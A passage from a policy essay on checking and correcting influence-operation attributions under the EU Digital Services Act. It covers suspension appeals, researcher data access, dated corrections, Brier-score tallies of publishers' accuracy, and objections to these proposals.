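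These bodies have trouble reviewing suspensions, the usual result of an influence-operation label. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them the platform sent no content, so the centre found for the user by default. It had accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts, but could examine the evidence in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those.

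A default decision doesn't show whether the account was genuine, since a real operative would win one just as easily. Better cooperation would solve only part of the problem. The centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, whereas a platform removes a network because its accounts share logins and devices. A reviewer who sees one harmless post about a battery plant can't test that evidence. The platform would have to show which accounts shared which devices, and when.

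The electrician would get no help from this centre because it excludes cases of hacked accounts and impersonation. It also doesn't cover X. Hungary's body has rejected cases about accounts suspended after hacking, so people whose accounts were stolen by an operation may be unable to get an independent review.

Users can also complain to a national regulator. In October 2026 X lost a case in Ireland's High Court, where it had argued that the Irish regulator was exceeding its powers in handling user complaints, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026). Whether users can sue a platform directly for breaching the Act remains unsettled, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026).

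These rights cover only what a platform does to an account or a post. The electrician can contest his suspension, but the Act gives him no appeal against the ministry's announcement or a security company's report. To challenge either, he would have to use defamation law, as the Utah groups did.

### Data access for outside researchers

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get platform data. The largest platforms must give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data, in real time where technically possible. For non-public data, a researcher needs approval from the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for most large platforms is Ireland.

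Access to non-public data has been slow. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe a request for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 election. Their team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. The request failed five of seven conditions. The team couldn't prove that its members were university researchers because it had sent documents in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data.

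By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for access to platform data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that nobody had yet obtained access. Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a conference keynote. Researchers also have to apply separately for each platform, although influence operations routinely use several.

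The conditions exclude some of the people best placed to check a label. Researchers must be independent from commercial interests (European Commission, 2025), so a firm that sells monitoring would probably not qualify. But in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to its list of very large services under the Act, as Peers notes, so researchers can now at least apply for data from OpenAI, which has published several of the year's attributions.

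### Dated corrections and a public tally

When a label turns out to be wrong, the publisher should say which link failed. Suppose that six months after the Norrby announcement, a leaked invoice shows that the battery maker paid for the posts. The accounts were still fake and the operators were still in Chengdu. The ministry should leave the original text in place, add the date and the new finding, and tell everyone it sent the first version to. In the platform's archive, each account should have a separate field for every link, so a researcher who downloads it next year finds "state: no, corrected 4 September" beside "fake: yes". If Twitter's archive had worked this way, the accounts Twitter later attributed to a Venezuelan business would be much harder to mistake for state activity.

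A public tally could show how reliable a publisher is, which corrections to single labels don't. For each attribution, it would record the stated probability and, once the facts were known, whether the label was right. Forecasters use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a right label as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A publisher that always says 95% but is right 80% of the time scores about 0.18 on average. If it said 80% instead, it would score 0.16, so admitting doubt would improve its score.

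Twenty labels that have since been confirmed or refuted would be enough to reveal serious overconfidence. If a publisher's 95% confidence labels were right 95% of the time, the chance of four or more errors in twenty would be less than 2%.

Establishing whether a label was correct is the difficult part of scoring publishers, and it can take years, as it did after the TV5Monde attack. Many labels will never be settled, and counting those as correct would inflate every publisher's score. A publisher could also get an excellent score by publishing only easy cases. To prevent that, it could deposit its unpublished assessments with an outside body on the day it makes them and open them some years later, so that operations it missed also count against it.

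### Objections

Publishing evidence helps operators, because forgers like those behind Olympic Destroyer can learn from it what to copy. But some evidence helps them more than the rest. Once a platform has removed the accounts, operators learn little from the published names and posts, whereas the signal that exposed the accounts might catch the next network if it stays secret.

Article 42 of the Act lets a platform remove sensitive passages from its published risk and audit reports, but requires it to send regulators the full versions with its reasons for the cuts. A similar rule for attributions would let regulators check the evidence withheld from the public. The public would still have to trust the regulator, which is a problem where the regulator answers to the government making the accusation.

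Appeals and data requests take too long to check or correct a label during an election campaign. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a case, and a data request takes about 80 working days, but only 14 days separated the first round of Romania's election from the planned runoff. Platforms can still remove fake accounts and publish what they did within hours, and a second team can examine the main alternative explanations in an afternoon. Institutions can also audit their thresholds and collect baselines months before the vote.

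Voters sometimes urgently need to know who is paying for an influence operation, as in Moldova's referendum. In such cases, waiting for 90% confidence in an attribution may do more harm than publishing at 75%. The publisher should then state its confidence and a date by which it will report again, even if the election is over by then.

Outside reviewers may also be partisan or short of data. Republicans in Congress distrusted Stanford's researchers, Democrats distrust the House Judiciary Committee's reports, and a platform that picks its own reviewers can drop those whose findings are inconvenient. An institution can test reviewers by including cases whose answers it already knows, such as genuine newsrooms and fan clubs that look like operations. The results will soon show if a reviewer clears every network that helps one party or condemns every network that hurts it.

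A shortage of data is harder to fix, but reviewers can report that they could not assess a case, which is a useful finding. Appeals Centre Europe would give users a more accurate picture if it reported its default decisions that way instead of as victories.
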